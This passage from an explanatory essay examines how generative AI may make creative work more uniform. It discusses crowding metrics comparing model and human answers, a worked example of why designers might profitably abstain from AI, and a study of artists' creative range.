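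Early adopters can increase a field's variety if AI-assisted work differs more from human work than human works differ from one another. With *D*_HA at 1.1 and *D*_A at 0.9, for example, variety peaks at about 1.03 when a third of people use AI, then drops to 0.9 when everyone does. Nguyen and colleagues found several such peaks when the AI drew on several models and personas.

### Measuring the crowding that a model adds

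Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a test that doesn't require people to work with the model. It compares a model's answers with one another, then does the same for people's unaided answers to the same task.

They call the average resemblance between two answers crowding and score it from 0 to 1. If κ_H is the crowding among human answers and κ_A the crowding among the model's answers, they define

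$$\Delta=\max(0,\ \kappa_A-\kappa_H),\qquad \rho=\frac{1-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_H}$$

Δ is the excess crowding, or how much the model adds to people's ordinary tendency to think alike. The ratio ρ is the model's variety divided by human variety. When ρ is 1 or more, the model adds no crowding.

Azad and Baten used 87 stories posted on Reddit, 3,047 unusual uses for objects from an earlier study, and 659 smartphone slogans they collected from 95 people. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave 50 answers per task. All nine combinations of model and type of task had a ρ below 1. The worst was GPT-5.4 on slogans, with a ρ of 0.18 and a Δ of 0.33. Those figures imply an average resemblance of about 0.60 between two human slogans and about 0.93 between two of GPT-5.4's.

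The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how one measures similarity. When Azad and Baten used embeddings, Claude's suggested uses for objects had a ρ of 0.31. When they instead counted how often two answers proposed the same underlying use, Claude's ρ rose to 0.72 and Gemini's reached 0.94. The models still fell short of people, but by much less.

Changing the prompt helped. When the researchers gave the models 32 different personality profiles instead of one neutral instruction, ρ rose in eight of the nine combinations. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it rose from 0.18 to about 0.93, and Δ fell to 0.03.

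They then turned Δ into a cost. If *X* other people use the same model and γ is the value of having distinctive work, a user loses

$$C(X)=\gamma\left(1-e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

With a Δ of 0.33, one other user reduces the value of distinctiveness by 28%, and ten reduce it by 96%. With a Δ of 0.03, ten other users reduce it by about 26%. On this account, a person should use the model only if the benefit exceeds this loss.

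The formula treats Δ as the chance that somebody else's work overlaps with yours, which makes sense when Δ comes from counting repeated ideas but less sense when it is a gap between two embedding scores. A gap of 0.33 does not mean that a third of rivals have the same slogan, so the percentages are much less trustworthy than the ranking of models and prompts. The test also leaves out everything people do to a model's answers before publishing them, which recovered a good deal of variety in the experiments described above.

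### Abstaining for profit

The same logic gives designers a competitive reason to avoid AI, apart from ethics or love of the craft. If most rivals use a tool's default look, using the tool makes a designer's work look like theirs, and the designer can do better without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 similar designers compete for work. Using the default saves a designer 20 per project, in any currency. But clients pay less for work that resembles everyone else's, so she also loses 50*s*, where *s* is the share of designers who use the default. Each user's net gain is 20 − 50*s*, and designers who don't use it neither gain nor lose.

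| Designers using the default | Gain for each user | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −5 | −250 |

As long as users gain something, another designer has a reason to join them. Adoption stops at 40 designers, when the gain reaches zero. The other 60 abstain only because using the default would not benefit them.

The group does best with only 20 users, though. If a share *s* of designers use the default, the total gain per designer in the field is *s*(20 − 50*s*), which peaks at *s* = 0.2. Adoption goes past that point because designers have no reason to count the losses they cause others. The 21st user gains 9.5, so she joins, but the added crowding takes 0.5 from each of the other 20 users, or 10 in total, which leaves the group worse off by 0.5. By the time 40 designers use the default, crowding has eliminated the whole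 benefit.

So some designers avoid generative AI purely because it is more profitable for them, but too few do. If a professional body charged each user 10, adoption would stop at 20, but no professional body in design has that power.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- All designers save the same amount. In reality, the most skilled may save or gain little, as the experiments with writers suggest, so they would probably abstain first.
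- Everyone knows the gain and the share of users. Doshi and Hauser's writers didn't rate their own stories any higher when they had AI ideas, so people may misjudge even their own benefit.
- Crowding hurts only the people who use the default. When a default copies an existing style, it also hurts abstainers who already worked that way.
- The cost rises in a straight line. In Azad and Baten's formula it levels off at γ, so if distinctiveness is worth less than the 20 a designer saves, everyone adopts the tool however crowded it gets.

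### Three things that change the outcome

**Steering away from the default.** Suppose a designer can direct the tool to a different look by giving up 8 of the 20 she saves. If every designer who did this got a different look, each would gain 12 whatever the others did. Designers would use the default only until its gain fell to 12, which happens at 16 users. The other 84 would steer, nobody would go without the tool, and the total gain would be 1,200 instead of 0.

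That outcome requires steering to lead people to different designs, and Parikh's request for an unusual fruit showed that models can also converge on the same second answer. If the steered designs share a second common look, and its penalty is also 50 times the share of designers using it, 40 designers will use the first look and 24 the second, at which point the second look's gain of 12 is used up. Only 36 will abstain, and the total gain will again be 0. Khan and Wester built a tool that shows users a map of a model's common answers and marks how far their own draft is from them. However, each map covers one model's answers to one prompt and doesn't include what other users have made.

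A client who sees one proposal cannot know that a rival designer's client received a similar one. If only half of clients notice, the cost might fall to 25 times the share of designers using the default. 80 designers would then adopt it, although the group would do best with 40. If nobody notices, all 100 use the default and each keeps the full 20. The designers then have no economic problem, even though the field's work is as uniform as it can be.

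In that case, any loss falls on the public or on clients who later find that customers confuse them with a competitor. The example includes neither these losses nor the benefit to clients if designers pass on their savings as lower prices.

The original example assumes that an abstainer's income stays the same while her rivals' costs fall. If users instead cut their prices, and each abstainer loses 30*s*, where *s* is the share of users, then using the default leaves a designer 20 − 20*s* better off than abstaining. That difference is positive until every designer has adopted the default. At that point each designer is 30 worse off than before the tool arrived, and she would also lose 30 by abstaining alone, so no one can do better by switching on her own. This is the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described, and it requires price competition as well as sameness.

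If clients paid extra for human work, that would counteract the narrowing, but the evidence that they do is weak. The artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed reported both lost income and new customers for handmade work. A market could easily divide, with designers who avoid AI doing well among clients who want distinctive work and losing those who mainly want low prices.

### People who would not have made anything

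All these calculations hold the number of designers fixed. But AI also lets people, such as a café owner who couldn't afford a website, make things they otherwise wouldn't have. Their work may add to the field's overall variety even if most of it looks alike.

How to measure this narrowing depends on how diversity is defined. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) uses an existing definition with three parts: how many kinds of thing there are, how evenly the items are spread among them, and how different the kinds are. New participants can increase the number of kinds while making the spread less even.

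Suppose 100 websites are spread equally over 10 looks. AI then allows 100 more people to publish a site. Eighty of them accept a single new default look, and the other 20 are spread equally over five further looks. The number of looks rises from 10 to 16, but the effective number falls from 10 to about 9.5. No existing site has disappeared or changed, and someone searching for an unusual site has more to find. But someone who comes across sites at random sees the default look 40% of the time.

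The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from visual art. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists on an online platform from August 2021 to December 2023. They used software to describe each picture's subject in words, then mapped the descriptions so that similar subjects lay close together. They drew a boundary around all the pictures on this map, like a skin stretched over them, and counted the pictures at its corners, which have the most unusual subjects.

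Artists who adopted AI had about the same range as similar artists who didn't, both before the first version of Midjourney appeared in February 2022 and for some months afterwards. The adopters' range began to exceed the others' after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. This model was open, so artists could retrain it on niche material and share the results. The making of unusual pictures also became more evenly spread among AI users. Their top tenth of contributors made nearly 35% of these pictures before the tools arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who did not use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

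AI users produced more unusual pictures in total because they made so many more pictures, although a smaller proportion of their work was unusual. For example, an artist who goes from one unusual picture in 10 to two in 40 has made twice as many unusual pictures, but their share of her work has fallen from 10% to 5%. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that working with AI helped artists beyond increasing their output.

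Their measure can show whether anyone is exploring new subjects, but it reveals little about how alike typical works are, because a thousand nearly identical portraits would not move the boundary. The researchers also deliberately left out visual style, so the measure would not detect a shared look. Because they compared artists on one platform, the study shows that more artists contributed unusual subjects, but not how many people took up art because of AI.

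Wider participation is still a serious objection to the claim that AI narrows culture. Every participant in Doshi and Hauser's experiment wrote a story, with or without AI help, so the experiment could not show whether AI leads people to write stories they otherwise wouldn't. A study of websites could test this by comparing towns or trades where AI tools spread early with similar ones where they spread late, and counting both the new sites and the different designs among them.
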